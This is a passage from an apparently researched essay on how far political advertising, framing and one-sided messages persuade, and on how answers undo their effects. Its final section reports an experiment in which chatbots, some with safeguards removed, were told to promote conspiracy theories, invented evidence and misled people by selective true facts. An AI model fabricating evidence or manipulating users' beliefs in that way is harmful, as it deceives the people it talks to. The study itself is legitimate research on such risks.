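Testing can also improve the messages. Hewitt and colleagues found that an advertisement could easily be 50% more or less effective than the average, but neither academic theories nor campaign professionals' rules of thumb reliably predicted which ones would do best. In their simulation, a Senate campaign with a $5 million advertising budget gains about 25,000 votes without testing and about 40,000 with it. The simulation assumes that when people see the advertisements at home, the differences between them shrink in proportion to their average effect, which nobody has properly tested. If this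 is right, campaigns with equal budgets would not cancel out when only one tested its advertisements.

The information account implies that an audience should be easier to persuade when it has heard little about a subject, whether or not the persuader has rivals. But even a persuader without rivals would gradually lose this advantage, because their own messages inform the audience. After enough messages, the audience will be as hard to persuade as voters who have heard about Trump for a decade.

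### Adding or removing a whole stream of advertising

Most of these experiments changed one message or one visit. A few changed much more, so they come closer to measuring a campaign's gross effect. How to interpret them depends on whether the researchers varied one side's advertising or both sides' together.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) studied online advertisements by a Democratic-leaning group in a US House race in Florida. Only that group's advertisements varied between precincts. People saw them more than 1.1 million times but watched them to the end only about 100,000 times. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote share was −0.04 percentage points with a standard error of 0.85, so the study could have missed a gain or loss of more than a point.

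Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues tested a far larger one-sided programme in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (2023). The programme spent $8.9 million over eight months in 2020 on social media advertisements for Biden and against Trump in five battleground states. It targeted voters whom the campaign considered persuadable and who knew little or a moderate amount about politics. On average, the advertisements had no detectable effect on turnout, although the effect may have differed between groups of voters. Turnout records don't include vote choice, so the result doesn't establish whether the advertisements changed which candidate anyone voted for.

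The most recent large experiment is reported in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked with Meta and recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta replaced all political advertisements with other advertisements in the feeds of a randomly chosen part of each group. Facebook users whose feeds were unchanged saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

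Removing the ads had no detectable effect on people's votes, ratings of Trump, political knowledge or turnout. But the experiment removed both sides' ads together, so the main result does not show whether the ads had no effect or cancelled each other out.

Allcott and colleagues partly got around this, because people mostly saw advertisements from the party they already supported. On Facebook, 92% of the presidential advertisements that Democrats saw favoured the Democrats, and 66% of those that Republicans saw favoured the Republicans. Removing all advertisements from Democrats' feeds was therefore much like removing only the Democratic ones, and the same was true to a lesser extent for Republicans.

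The results count net votes, so a person who switches from one candidate to the other counts as two. Seeing the advertisements gained Biden an estimated 2.3 net votes per hundred Democrats and Trump 1.3 per hundred Republicans. The pooled estimate is 2.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.2. These estimates are consistent with each party's advertising helping its own candidate a little, as the cancellation claim predicts, but also with no effect. An effect at the upper end of the interval would be worth about two percentage points of vote share among the people who saw the advertisements, which is substantial in a close election.

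Facebook users mostly saw advertisements for candidates they already liked, so even a precise estimate would show little about persuading opponents or the undecided. Nearly half of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, and only about a quarter tried to persuade. Television advertising and news coverage continued for everyone, so the experiment measured what one channel added to the rest of the campaign.

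To measure the gross effect of one side's whole campaign, researchers would have to randomize entire campaigns. Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party committee could randomly choose which legislative districts to target. The rival party would then face a full campaign in some districts and a much weaker one in others. If it noticed and adjusted its own spending, the experiment would measure the campaign's effect together with the opponent's response.

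## Elections in which one side advertised much more

Comparing counties across the borders of television markets is a rough substitute for randomizing whole campaigns. American campaigns buy most of their television time by market, a group of counties usually around a large city. Two neighbouring counties in different markets can therefore see very different amounts of advertising. Researchers have used these differences to estimate how much a campaign gains by advertising more than its rival.

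In presidential elections, even a large advantage in advertising adds only a fraction of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share. The same advantage has a larger effect in races for lower offices, where voters know less about the candidates. These results partly support the cancellation claim, since rival advertisements do offset each other, but each side's advertising has a fairly small effect on its own.

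### Voters on the wrong side of a border

Some people in safe states see presidential campaign advertising aimed at a neighbouring battleground state because they share a television market with it. Huber and Arceneaux (2007), in *Identifying the Persuasive Effects of Presidential Advertising*, studied such people in the 2000 election by matching records of the advertisements broadcast in each market with residents' answers to a large national survey. Some residents saw heavy advertising from both sides, and others saw it from only one.

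*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) says the study showed that advertisements influenced voting intentions partly by changing what people thought of the candidates, though people don't always vote as they intend. Hill and colleagues also point out that Huber and Arceneaux added together the advertisements from a 30-day period, so their estimate mixes fresh effects with faded ones.

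*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared the votes cast in neighbouring counties of the same state that belonged to different television markets, using the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Fayette and Shelby Counties in Illinois, for example, are both rural and have about 22,000 people each. Fayette is in the St. Louis market, which also serves Missouri, where the 2008 race was close. St. Louis stations aired thousands of presidential advertisements in the last sixty days of that campaign, while stations in Shelby's market aired fewer than twenty.

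Border counties make up only about 5% of a typical market's population, so campaigns had little reason to plan around them. Spenkuch and Toniatti also accounted for lasting differences between the counties by measuring how each county's vote changed from election to election. They used audience data to estimate how many advertisements the average adult in each county had seen. These estimates averaged 71 and ranged from almost none to more than 450.

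When voters saw about 21 more advertisements for the Democrat than for the Republican, the Democrat's lead grew by 0.5 to 0.7 points. The Democrat's vote share rose by half as much, roughly a quarter to a third of a point.

The true effect may be somewhat larger than the estimate, because some households near a border pick up the neighbouring market's stations. On the extreme assumption that a fifth of the households near a border watched only those stations, the true effect would be about two-thirds larger.

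### How much cancelled out in 2008

Barack Obama advertised much more than John McCain in 2008. In the last sixty days, the average adult saw about 45 advertisements for Obama and almost 30 for McCain. Spenkuch and Toniatti calculate that all this advertising affected about 2.2 million voting decisions, among 206 million eligible voters. If Obama had advertised only as much as McCain, his lead would have shrunk by just over half a million votes.

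Most of the advertising's effect therefore cancelled out, much as Zaller had suspected, but the amount that cancelled was small. If 15 extra viewings per person produced half a million votes, McCain's 30 produced about a million. Obama would have gained roughly that many, or about half a percent of the eligible electorate, if McCain had not advertised. A million votes could decide a close election, but the cancellation claim might lead us to expect a much larger effect.

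This calculation assumes that the thirtieth advertisement works as well as the first. If the first few messages instead produce most of the persuasion, as in the logarithmic curve described earlier, a campaign could have a large total effect even though each additional advertisement adds very little. The border studies can test this because some counties saw almost no presidential advertising and others saw hundreds of spots per person. Spenkuch and Toniatti found roughly constant returns. Sides and colleagues found little sign of diminishing returns except at very high volumes, and even there more advertising still seemed to help. Television advertising therefore does not seem to have a large gross effect that saturation makes hard to detect.

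There is also little sign that rival advertisements make each other less convincing. Spenkuch and Toniatti found no clear difference in the effect of advertisements between battleground states and the rest of the country, and neither did Coppock and colleagues in their survey experiments.

However, residents of a county with no advertisements still follow the national news, hear both candidates speak, and know which party each candidate belongs to. So these studies estimate how much a candidate gains when a rival stops advertising. The gain might be much larger if the rival disappeared altogether.

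Some past presidential elections had larger imbalances. In *How the campaigns battle for electoral college victory*, a Niskanen Center interview, a researcher describes significant gaps in television spending before 1976, most obviously between Richard Nixon and George McGovern in 1972. The researcher expected larger campaign effects in that period and reports that the data matched this expectation. Unlike the imbalances at market borders, however, these gaps were not accidental, because a candidate who is far behind may struggle to raise money. A large lead can therefore cause a spending gap as well as result from one.

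### Races for lower offices

Sides and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. For each county's market, they subtracted the number of Republican advertisement airings in the last two months from the number of Democratic ones. They then estimated how this difference affected the vote, once using all counties with advertising data and once using only neighbouring counties on either side of a market border.

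The table gives the range of the two estimates. The last column shows them multiplied by the average number of Republican airings, which is roughly how much Democrats would have gained if Republicans had stopped advertising and nothing else had changed.

| Office | Gain in vote share per 100 extra airings (points) | Average Republican airings | Democrats' gain if those airings stopped (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
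| President | 0.02–0.03 | 1,171 | 0.2–0.3 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1,637 | 0.6–0.9 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1,788 | 1.0–1.6 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 | 375 | 0.3 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 296 | 0.6–0.8 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 79 | 0.3 |

An advertisement in a race for state treasurer moves over ten times as many votes as one in a presidential race. But candidates for treasurer advertise so little that, if a rival did not advertise, they would gain no more than a presidential candidate would in the same position. A candidate for governor would gain the most, because voters in those races are fairly persuadable and both sides advertise heavily.

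Some imbalances were much larger than these averages. The biggest Democratic advantage in any county was about 10,500 airings in a presidential race and 14,500 in a Senate race. At the rates in the table, these advantages would be worth 2 to 3 points and 5.5 to 8 points respectively. Both estimates are probably too high, because Sides and colleagues found diminishing returns in this range.

Advantages of that size are rare, because the two sides usually match each other's advertising. For a more realistic range, Sides and colleagues compared a large Republican advantage with a large Democratic one, each three standard deviations from the average for that pair of counties. Going from one to the other changes the vote by 0.5 points in presidential races, about 1 point in Senate races and 1.35 points in races for governor. A side that went from level with its rival to an advantage of this size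 would gain about half as much.

The estimated effect of advertising depends heavily on the method. When Sides and colleagues compared counties in a presidential election, adjusting only for the year, 100 extra airings appeared to add 0.16 points, almost nine times their estimate from neighbouring counties. Much of the apparent effect arose because campaigns advertised more in places where they would have done well anyway.

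The differences between offices fit the information account. In surveys from 2006 to 2018, 15% of people could not say how liberal or conservative the presidential candidates were, compared with 47% for House candidates. Advertising reduced the number of "don't know" answers much more in House and Senate races than in presidential ones.

Spenkuch and Toniatti found a related pattern across counties. Ten extra viewings changed the lead in the presidential race by 0.44 points in counties with relatively few college graduates and by 0.23 points in those with more. This could mean that less educated voters had less information to begin with, but the two groups of counties also differ in many other ways.

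Sides and colleagues estimate that one extra vote costs about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. At that rate, a $2 million advantage in a Senate race would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to have changed the result of several recent Senate races.

### Ballot measures

Ballot measures resemble the races at the bottom of the table. They carry no party label, and many voters may know little about them before the campaign. Kalla and Broockman's pooled experiments showed that campaign contact persuades people in these contests. One side also often has far more money, for instance when an industry fights a new tax.

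Sides and colleagues studied only races between candidates, so applying their estimates to ballot measures requires some guesswork. If voters were as persuadable on ballot measures as they are in elections for state treasurer, an advantage of 1,000 airings would be worth about 3.5 points. That would be enough to decide a close vote, but not to pass a measure that 60% of voters opposed.

Comparing spending on ballot measures with their results cannot show how much the advertising persuaded voters, because donors may decide where to spend based on a measure's chances of passing. Such comparisons mislead in candidate races for the same reason. An industry that spends heavily only against measures likely to pass will seem to waste its money even if every advertisement helps. Conversely, a measure with broad support may attract donors because it is popular, and its victory will then make them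 look more persuasive than they were.

To separate the two, researchers would need something like a border between media markets, where similar voters saw different amounts of advertising about the same ballot measure. Even then, voters might follow a newspaper, union or party that had taken a position, so a side that runs most of the ads may still face effective opposition.

### Whether the advertising changed minds

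An advertising advantage can win votes by changing people's preferences or by changing who turns out. The difference matters to a persuader who wants people to believe something, because getting supporters to the polls does not convince anyone.

Spenkuch and Toniatti found that total advertising had almost no effect on overall turnout, but advertising seemed to change which party's supporters voted. They used the records of millions of registered voters in 2008 and 2012 to compare people who lived close to a market border, on either side. On the side with about twenty more advertisements for the Democrat, the turnout gap between registered Democrats and Republicans moved in the Democrats' favour by 0.9 to 2.3 points, depending on the calculation. If more than 80% of partisans vote for their own party's candidate, this change in turnout could explain most or all of advertising's effect on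 the result.

Sides and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence that advertising works by bringing a party's supporters to the polls. If it did, an advertisement for the Democratic presidential candidate should also help the party's candidates for Senate and governor. Among neighbouring counties, they saw no consistent sign of this, and no link between a party's overall advertising advantage and its supporters' turnout. Turnout also cannot easily explain why an airing has a much larger effect in a race for treasurer than in one for president, since a person who comes to vote in one race can vote in both.

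The evidence for persuasion is stronger for lower offices, but the question remains open for presidential races. Spenkuch and Toniatti's estimates come mostly from people who lived within five kilometres of a border, about 2% of the voters in their records. Sides and colleagues used whole counties and could have missed a small effect on turnout. If Spenkuch and Toniatti are right, presidential advertising changes even fewer minds than its small effect on votes suggests.

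### The Texas campaign and how quickly its effect faded

The Texas experiment, which randomized advertising for Governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign, produced a much larger effect. Gerber and colleagues ran about $2 million of television and radio advertising across 18 markets. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specializes in randomized experiments, the ads ran for three weeks in January, before the March primary. Interviewers surveyed a new random sample of voters in each market every day.

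The largest volume of television advertising improved Perry's standing by about 6 points, but the gain was gone a week later. Radio had no significant effect. The main television spot contained little information. It showed Texas landscapes and ordinary citizens while Perry said he was proud of the state and mentioned some recent accomplishments.

J-PAL estimates that the maximum volume of advertising cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded. This is far less than the $125 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimate for races for governor. But a campaign has to spend the $5 again every week to keep a voter persuaded, and only the spending just before the election wins votes.

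Weak opposition may explain the large effect in the Texas experiment, because the advertisements ran ten months before the general election. Spenkuch and Toniatti note that average spending per market was more than ten times as high in the presidential races they studied. The effect may also have been larger because the Texas interviewers asked people about the race while the advertisements were still on the air, whereas the border studies counted votes at the end of a campaign.

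The next table converts the main estimates to a common scale, points of vote share for every ten extra advertisements that the average person saw. Sides and colleagues calculated that 100 airings in the 2012 presidential race amounted to three or four viewings per person. The conversion of their estimates rests on the assumption that the same ratio held in other races.

The table also includes an estimate for primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Bird and Peress (2025), in *Estimating the Persuasive Effects of Advertising in Presidential Primary Elections*, used a statistical model to predict what a candidate would gain from advertising if nobody else advertised. For the 2000 Democratic race between Al Gore and Bill Bradley, they estimated that either man would have gained about 1.5 points from ten viewings of a positive advertisement and about 2.5 points from ten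 viewings of an attack on his opponent.

| Contest | Source | Outcome | Gain per ten extra viewings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2000–2016 | Sides and colleagues | Votes | 0.05–0.09 |
| President, 2004–2012 | Spenkuch and Toniatti | Votes | 0.12–0.16 |
| Governor, 2000–2018 | Sides and colleagues | Votes | 0.14–0.29 |
| State treasurer, 2000–2018 | Sides and colleagues | Votes | 0.8–1.2 |
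| Democratic presidential primary, 2000 | Bird and Peress | Predicted vote share | 1.5 (positive), 2.5 (attack) |
| Governor of Texas, January 2006 | Gerber and colleagues | Survey answers in the same week | 4.7 |

The Texas effect is at least 16 times the estimate for ordinary races for governor, but fading alone could account for most of the gap. Hill and colleagues estimated that the effect of advertising in such races has a half-life of one or two days. If a campaign spread its advertising evenly over the last 64 days, the period Sides and colleagues used, only about 3% to 5% of the total effect would remain on election day. That would reduce the Texas effect to 0.15 to 0.25 points per ten viewings, close to what Sides and colleagues found in races where both sides advertised.

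This check is rough. Real campaigns advertise more towards the end, so more of the effect should survive, but Kalla and Broockman's figures suggest that late advertising may have less effect to begin with. Still, a 5-point effect in January can shrink to a fraction of a point by November even without a strong opponent.

Bird and Peress's estimates are limited evidence about unopposed campaigns, because both candidates advertised in 2000 and the estimate for an unopposed one depends on the model being right about a situation that did not occur. The gain also depends on how popular a candidate already is. In that year's Republican primary, ten viewings of a positive advertisement added about 1.6 points for George W. Bush, who had a predicted 64% of the vote without any advertising. They added only 0.07 points for Gary Bauer, who had less than 1%, so he would not have become a contender even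 if the other candidates had not advertised.

### What survives until election day

Short-lived effects still matter if people vote before they fade. Hill and colleagues checked this with county results from the 2000 presidential election and found that advertising in the last few days did affect votes. They estimated that about half of the advertising effect remaining on election day came from the final week, and the other half from the previous five weeks.

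Sides and colleagues report that advertisements in the summer had no effect on the result, while those in September and October had roughly equal effects. If most of an effect disappears within days, we would expect the summer result, but October's advertisements should have counted for much more than September's. Campaigns that advertise heavily in one of these months probably do so in the other too, which makes their effects hard to separate. It is also possible that more of the effect lasts than the surveys suggest.

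Hill and colleagues describe laboratory studies of persuasion from the 1960s and 1970s in which most changes of opinion faded within days or weeks. The changes lasted longer when researchers repeated the message, made people write down their reactions, or told them that their peers had found it convincing. Most television advertisements can use only repetition.

How long persuasion lasts seems to depend partly on the audience's own effort. In a later experiment on urban growth, which Hill and colleagues also describe, strong arguments changed people's opinions, but most of the change had disappeared 21 days later. It lasted only in a small group who scored highest on a test of how much they enjoy thinking. People who think carefully about politics have usually chosen a candidate by the last weeks of a campaign, so late advertising mostly reaches people who don't stay persuaded for long.

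A persuader without rivals might therefore have a more lasting effect on a new subject than late in an election, because careful thinkers would not yet have made up their minds. But they are also the most likely to notice a bad argument, even when nobody points it out.

### Airtime fixed by law in Brazil

Brazilian law fixes how much television time each candidate gets. Da Silveira and De Mello (2011) used this rule to study elections for governor in *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes*. They argue that researchers have struggled to document the effects of advertising because most study the United States, where candidates and their supporters decide where to spend. Even the best studies of American elections have to look for places where the campaigns' choices did not matter.

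According to Plausibly Exogenous' *TV Advertising* (2024), a short summary of the research design, each candidate's share of television time in the first round depends on how many seats the candidate's coalition holds in the national parliament. If there is a second round, the two leading candidates get equal time.

Suppose one candidate has three times as much airtime as another in the first round, and both reach the second, where they have equal airtime. The same two candidates face the same voters a few weeks later, so if advertising matters, the one who had less airtime should gain ground. Neither can buy more airtime if the race is close, so this design avoids the matched spending that makes American elections hard to interpret.

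Supporters of the eliminated candidates complicate the comparison because they have to choose someone else in the second round. A candidate from a small coalition might attract them for reasons unrelated to television, such as being an outsider. The result is only as reliable as the method used to separate these voters' choices from the effect of airtime.

Spenkuch and Toniatti count this study among a handful of careful ones that found large electoral effects in newer democracies, whereas the effects found in older democracies are usually small. The effects may be larger in newer democracies because party loyalties are weaker there, or because voters have fewer other sources of information about the candidates. If so, the same imbalance in advertising would have a larger effect in Brazil than in the United States, and the American estimates would be a poor guide to what a dominant persuader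 could do elsewhere.

But the Brazilian comparison is between candidates with more and less airtime. Even in the first round, the candidate with less appears on television and can answer the leader.

### Backlash

Backlash could keep a campaign's gains near zero even without a rival. Vote totals and polls don't show backlash separately because they measure only the net result. Heersink, Peterson and Peterson (2020), in *Mobilization and Counter-Mobilization*, instead studied donations, which show which side each donor supports. They used data on more than 2 million donations to compare giving in the same postal areas on days with and without a public visit by a presidential or vice-presidential candidate to a swing state in 2016.

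Visits by either presidential candidate brought in money for both campaigns. On the day Hillary Clinton visited, donations to her campaign from the surrounding television market rose by about 16%, or $9,600, and Donald Trump's campaign received about one extra donation. A visit by Trump raised about $500 more for his own campaign and about $3,400 more for Clinton's. Part of the gap between those two amounts arose because Clinton already had many more donors. In percentage terms, Trump's visits increased donations to his own campaign by 5.5% and to hers by 7%.

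The sums are tiny by the standards of a presidential campaign, and people who donate are much more committed than the average voter. A Clinton supporter who gives money because Trump is in town was going to vote for Clinton anyway. Heersink and colleagues found that visits had no significant effect on voter registration, and they did not measure votes. So they showed that a campaign event can provoke the other side, but not that it reduces support for the visiting candidate.

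When Perry visited places during his 2006 campaign in Texas, his support in polls rose, but so did support for the Democratic challenger. If visits mainly help undecided voters make up their minds, both candidates could gain without anybody turning against Perry.

Television advertising does not seem to produce much backlash on average. Spenkuch and Toniatti measured each presidential candidate's votes as a share of all adults, so they could have detected advertising that raised the opponent's votes too. Their estimates suggest that advertising gained votes for the candidate it supported and cost the opponent some, although not all of the estimates are precise. Registered Republicans also tended to vote less where the Democrat had an advertising advantage. This result is also uncertain, but it is the opposite of what Heersink and colleagues found for donations.

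Some groups can still react badly without this showing in the average, as white voters did to the leaflet in North Carolina. A persuader can avoid some of these reactions by choosing its audience, which is easier for a canvasser or an online advertiser than for a candidate whose visit makes the local news.

Some of the reaction that Heersink and colleagues measured also depends on there being a rival campaign. Clinton's supporters could respond to a Trump visit by donating to her campaign. People who dislike an unopposed persuader may be just as annoyed, but they have no opposing campaign to support.

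## What happens when an unopposed message is later answered

In most of the elections described so far, both sides campaigned at the same time. In an experiment, researchers can let one side speak alone, measure how far opinions move, and then bring in the other side. This helps show how long an unopposed persuader can keep its gains. A good answer usually removes most of a one-sided message's effect if people hear it while they can still change their minds. It removes much less if the first persuader has prepared the audience for it.

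### What an answer does to a listener

An answer gives people reasons to take the other side. In Zaller's model, a few arguments against a proposal may be enough to change the opinion of someone who could previously recall only arguments for it. A rival can also attack the first speaker's honesty or competence, which casts doubt on everything that speaker said, including points the rival never mentions. An answer also lets people compare the two cases. For example, an argument for a new road may sound convincing until someone explains what the road would cost.

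Not everyone wants to compare the first message with the later answer. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Oxford Research Encyclopedias, 2022) groups people's reasons for resisting persuasion into accuracy, defence and social motives. Listeners who mainly want to be right have good reason to consider an answer, while those who want to stay consistent, or whose friends all believed the first message, have reason to reject it.

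### Messages that mention the other side

In 1953 the psychologists Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis published an experiment on how a persuaded audience responds to a later opposing argument. Before news of the first Soviet atomic test, American high-school students heard a talk arguing that the Soviet Union would need at least five more years to produce atomic bombs in large numbers. One version gave only the arguments for this view, while the other also discussed reasons to expect the bombs sooner. A week later, half of each group heard a second talk arguing that large-scale production was at most two years away.

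The table shows the net share of students who had moved towards the first talk's conclusion by the end.

| First talk | No answer | Answer a week later |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% |

When no answer followed, the one-sided and two-sided talks worked about equally well. An answer removed almost all of the one-sided talk's effect but barely reduced the effect of the two-sided talk.

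A persuader without rivals can therefore raise the likely objections itself and lose much less when a critic appears. One experiment on an unfamiliar subject cannot establish how general this is, and raising objections can backfire if the persuader handles them badly. Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) pooled the results of many experiments. Messages that raised and refuted objections were somewhat more persuasive than one-sided messages, but those that raised objections without refuting them were slightly less persuasive.

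### Beliefs that nobody has attacked

The psychologist William McGuire compared unchallenged beliefs to people raised in a germ-free environment, who look healthy but have no resistance to their first infection. He thought people could acquire resistance to persuasion by first encountering a weakened version of the opposing arguments, much as they acquire resistance to a disease from a vaccine. This became known as inoculation.

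To test the idea, McGuire needed beliefs that almost nobody had heard disputed. He chose widely accepted health and medical advice, such as brushing your teeth after every meal. McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis (1961) asked students to rate their agreement with such claims on a 15-point scale. Agreement averaged 12.6 among students who had read no attack on the claim and 6.6 among those who had just read one.

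Other students had prepared for the attack in an earlier session. After the attack, agreement averaged 7.4 among those who had worked through arguments supporting the claim and 10.3 among those who had worked through objections to it and refutations of those objections. Supporting arguments prevented only about an eighth of the damage, while refuted objections prevented about three-fifths. In a companion study, the refutations also gave some protection against objections the students had not seen before.

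A long one-sided campaign resembles the preparation that failed, because it gives people many supporting arguments but no practice in answering objections. Surveys taken during such a campaign could therefore show near-unanimous agreement even if a single good attack would break it.

But the students answered straight after the attack, so some of the drop may have been temporary. They also didn't risk losing friends or a job by changing their minds about toothbrushing. People may face more social pressure to keep a belief that a government or church has promoted for decades, as with Klapper's soldiers and their units.

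### Frames in competition

Political scientists have studied replies to persuasive messages mostly by testing frames, which are messages that make one consideration stand out. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) noted in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* that most framing experiments had given people only one side. They added groups that heard both sides.

In one of their survey experiments, people said whether they would let an extremist group hold a rally. People who heard the question framed as a matter of free speech were more willing to allow it, and those who heard about the risk of violence were less willing. People who heard both frames tended to choose the position that fitted their own values. The second frame therefore pushed the average back to where it began and also helped people work out which side they agreed with.

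*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, by Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007), reports experiments that varied the strength of the arguments. One experiment concerned a proposal to limit urban growth. Chong and Druckman first asked a separate group which arguments seemed convincing. The group rated preserving open space as a strong argument for the limits and the economic cost as a strong argument against them. It rated the claim that voters lacked the competence to decide the matter as a weak argument against the limits.

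People who heard two strong arguments on opposite sides ended up with opinions close to those of people who had heard neither. A strong argument beat a weak one, even when people heard the weak one more often, and a weak reply to a strong argument sometimes pushed people further towards the strong one. An audience can therefore hear plenty of opposing arguments and still be open to persuasion if those arguments are all weak.

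*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 framing experiments, a much larger body of evidence that points the same way. Frames had medium-sized effects on political attitudes overall (by the usual convention, about half a standard deviation) but only small ones (about a fifth) when people also heard a competing frame. The effects on behaviour were negligible, so even an unopposed frame may change what people tell an interviewer but little of what they do.

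In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that opposing messages tended to offset each other when people heard them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the later one, because much of the earlier one's effect had faded. Among these people, a late answer therefore has less influence to overcome.

*Counter-Framing Effects*, by Chong and Druckman, reports another experiment that followed participants over time and found the opposite pattern among people who were motivated to form strong opinions when they heard the first frame. These people thought about the first message, formed a firm opinion and tended to defend it against the reply. The best time to answer therefore depends on the audience. With inattentive people, it may be better to wait until just before they decide, but with people who make up their minds early, waiting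 gives the first speaker time to secure their support.

### Cigarette advertising and its answer

These experiments lasted minutes or weeks, but a case from American broadcasting lasted years. An industry advertised for a long time with little reply on the air, and then critics began to broadcast replies. Later, the industry's ads and most of the critics' messages went off the air together.

The reply began when a lawyer, John Banzhaf, complained about cigarette commercials on WCBS-TV in New York. He said that they filled five to ten minutes of each broadcast day and that the station's programmes about smoking and health were too few to offset them. In 1967 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials had to donate air time to anti-smoking messages, but it refused to require anything close to equal time. In 1970 broadcasters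 carried anti-smoking messages worth about $75 million, roughly a third of the value of the cigarette commercials.

Congress then banned cigarette commercials from radio and television from early January 1971. The mandatory anti-smoking messages ended at the same time, according to *Selected Actions of the U.S. Government Regarding the Regulation of Tobacco Sales*, a chronology by the CDC, the US public health agency. In *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), a federal court found nothing in the law to stop stations from airing their own views on smoking. But they no longer had to give anti-smoking messages free airtime, and the number of these messages fell sharply.

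The US Department of Agriculture estimated that consumption fell from about 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to about 3,990 in 1970, then rose to about 4,150 by 1973. The political scientist Gideon Doron cited this reversal to argue that the ban had suited the tobacco industry.

The reversal is surprising if a dollar of advertising was equally effective on both sides. The industry's air time was worth about three times as much as its opponents', so removing both sides' messages should have reduced smoking. Perhaps the anti-smoking messages were more effective because viewers had seen cigarette commercials for years and knew less about the health risks. The commercials may also have done more to get smokers to switch brands than to create new smokers. The economist James Hamilton (1972) estimated that the anti-smoking messages had reduced smoking by much more than cigarette advertising had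 increased it.

But broadcasting may not have caused either the fall or the rise. The Surgeon General's 1964 report had already made the dangers of smoking national news. Many states raised cigarette taxes in the 1960s, and after the ban the companies moved much of their advertising to newspapers, magazines and billboards. The rules changed for the whole country at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. The figures suggest that a much smaller campaign can counter a dominant one, and that its effect fades if the message isn't repeated, but they do not prove either.

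### Correcting what an AI has said

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used chatbots to create false beliefs and then correct them. Their four experiments involved 3,996 American adults. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. The typed conversations typically lasted five to ten minutes. In three of the experiments, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence.

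Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI might have given them false or fabricated information. A new chatbot with the full transcript of their earlier conversation then rebutted the false claims one by one.

The table gives the results of the first two experiments. One used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the other used the standard version. The numbers are changes in belief since the start, on the 100-point scale.

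| Stage | GPT-4o without safeguards | Standard GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After a chatbot argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| After the correction, same people | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| After a chatbot argued against the theory, other people | −12.1 | −12.9 |

The chatbots raised people's belief in the theories about as much as they lowered it, although fact-checks classified 91% of the theories as false. The corrections then left people more sceptical than they were at the start.

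In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, compared with 12.1 when a chatbot argued against a theory to people who had not been misled. If the messages were equally strong and their effects simply added, the two drops would be about the same. Learning that the first chatbot had deceived them probably made people discount the rest of its case, but the correction combined a warning with a rebuttal, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People who had just become more convinced also started from a higher level of belief, so their belief could drop further.

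The first conversation may still have had some effect after the correction. Corrected participants believed the theory less than they had at the start, but people who had heard only the case against it ended up with even lower belief, by about 6 points in the first experiment and almost 10 in the second. This gap could also have arisen because the correction concentrated on the first chatbot's false claims, while the opposing chatbot attacked the theory directly.

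Costello and colleagues' fourth experiment used four leading models of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Corrections again reversed the increases. This time, people a chatbot had argued out of a theory also received a correction, and they still doubted the theory afterward. So the correction did not simply return everyone to their original opinion, as it might have if people were only trying to please the researchers.

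Some misleading messages are harder to correct. In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Clearly false claims fell from 23% to 6% of those it made for the conspiracy theories, and its effect on belief fell to 4.6 points. Part of this drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. But it still persuaded some people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. A fact-checker who checks each claim in such a case may find little to correct, so an effective answer has to supply the missing context.

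Answers might also spread more easily than falsehoods. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Among people who heard the case against a theory, the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22 percentage points, while among those who heard the case for one, the share who would publicly support it rose by at most 9 points, whichever model they talked to. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, some of the people a chatbot misled would keep their new belief to themselves, while a good answer would reach people who had never spoken to the chatbot. But the participants knew that nobody would see these posts.

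The corrections in these experiments had advantages that few real critics have. They came immediately, everyone received them, and the correcting chatbot had exact knowledge of what the first one had said. The participants had been undecided less than an hour before and had probably told nobody about their new opinion. Costello and colleagues did not follow up with them, so the results don't show whether the false beliefs returned. An earlier study by some of the same researchers gives some reason for optimism, because people whom an AI had argued out of a conspiracy theory were still less convinced of it two months later.

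### When an answer fails

Ordinary corrections have smaller effects. *Fact-Checking*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 20,963 participants, found that fact-checks moved political beliefs towards the truth by 0.29 standard deviations on average. They were less effective when they refuted only part of a claim or dealt with campaign statements, both of which are common when one politician answers another.

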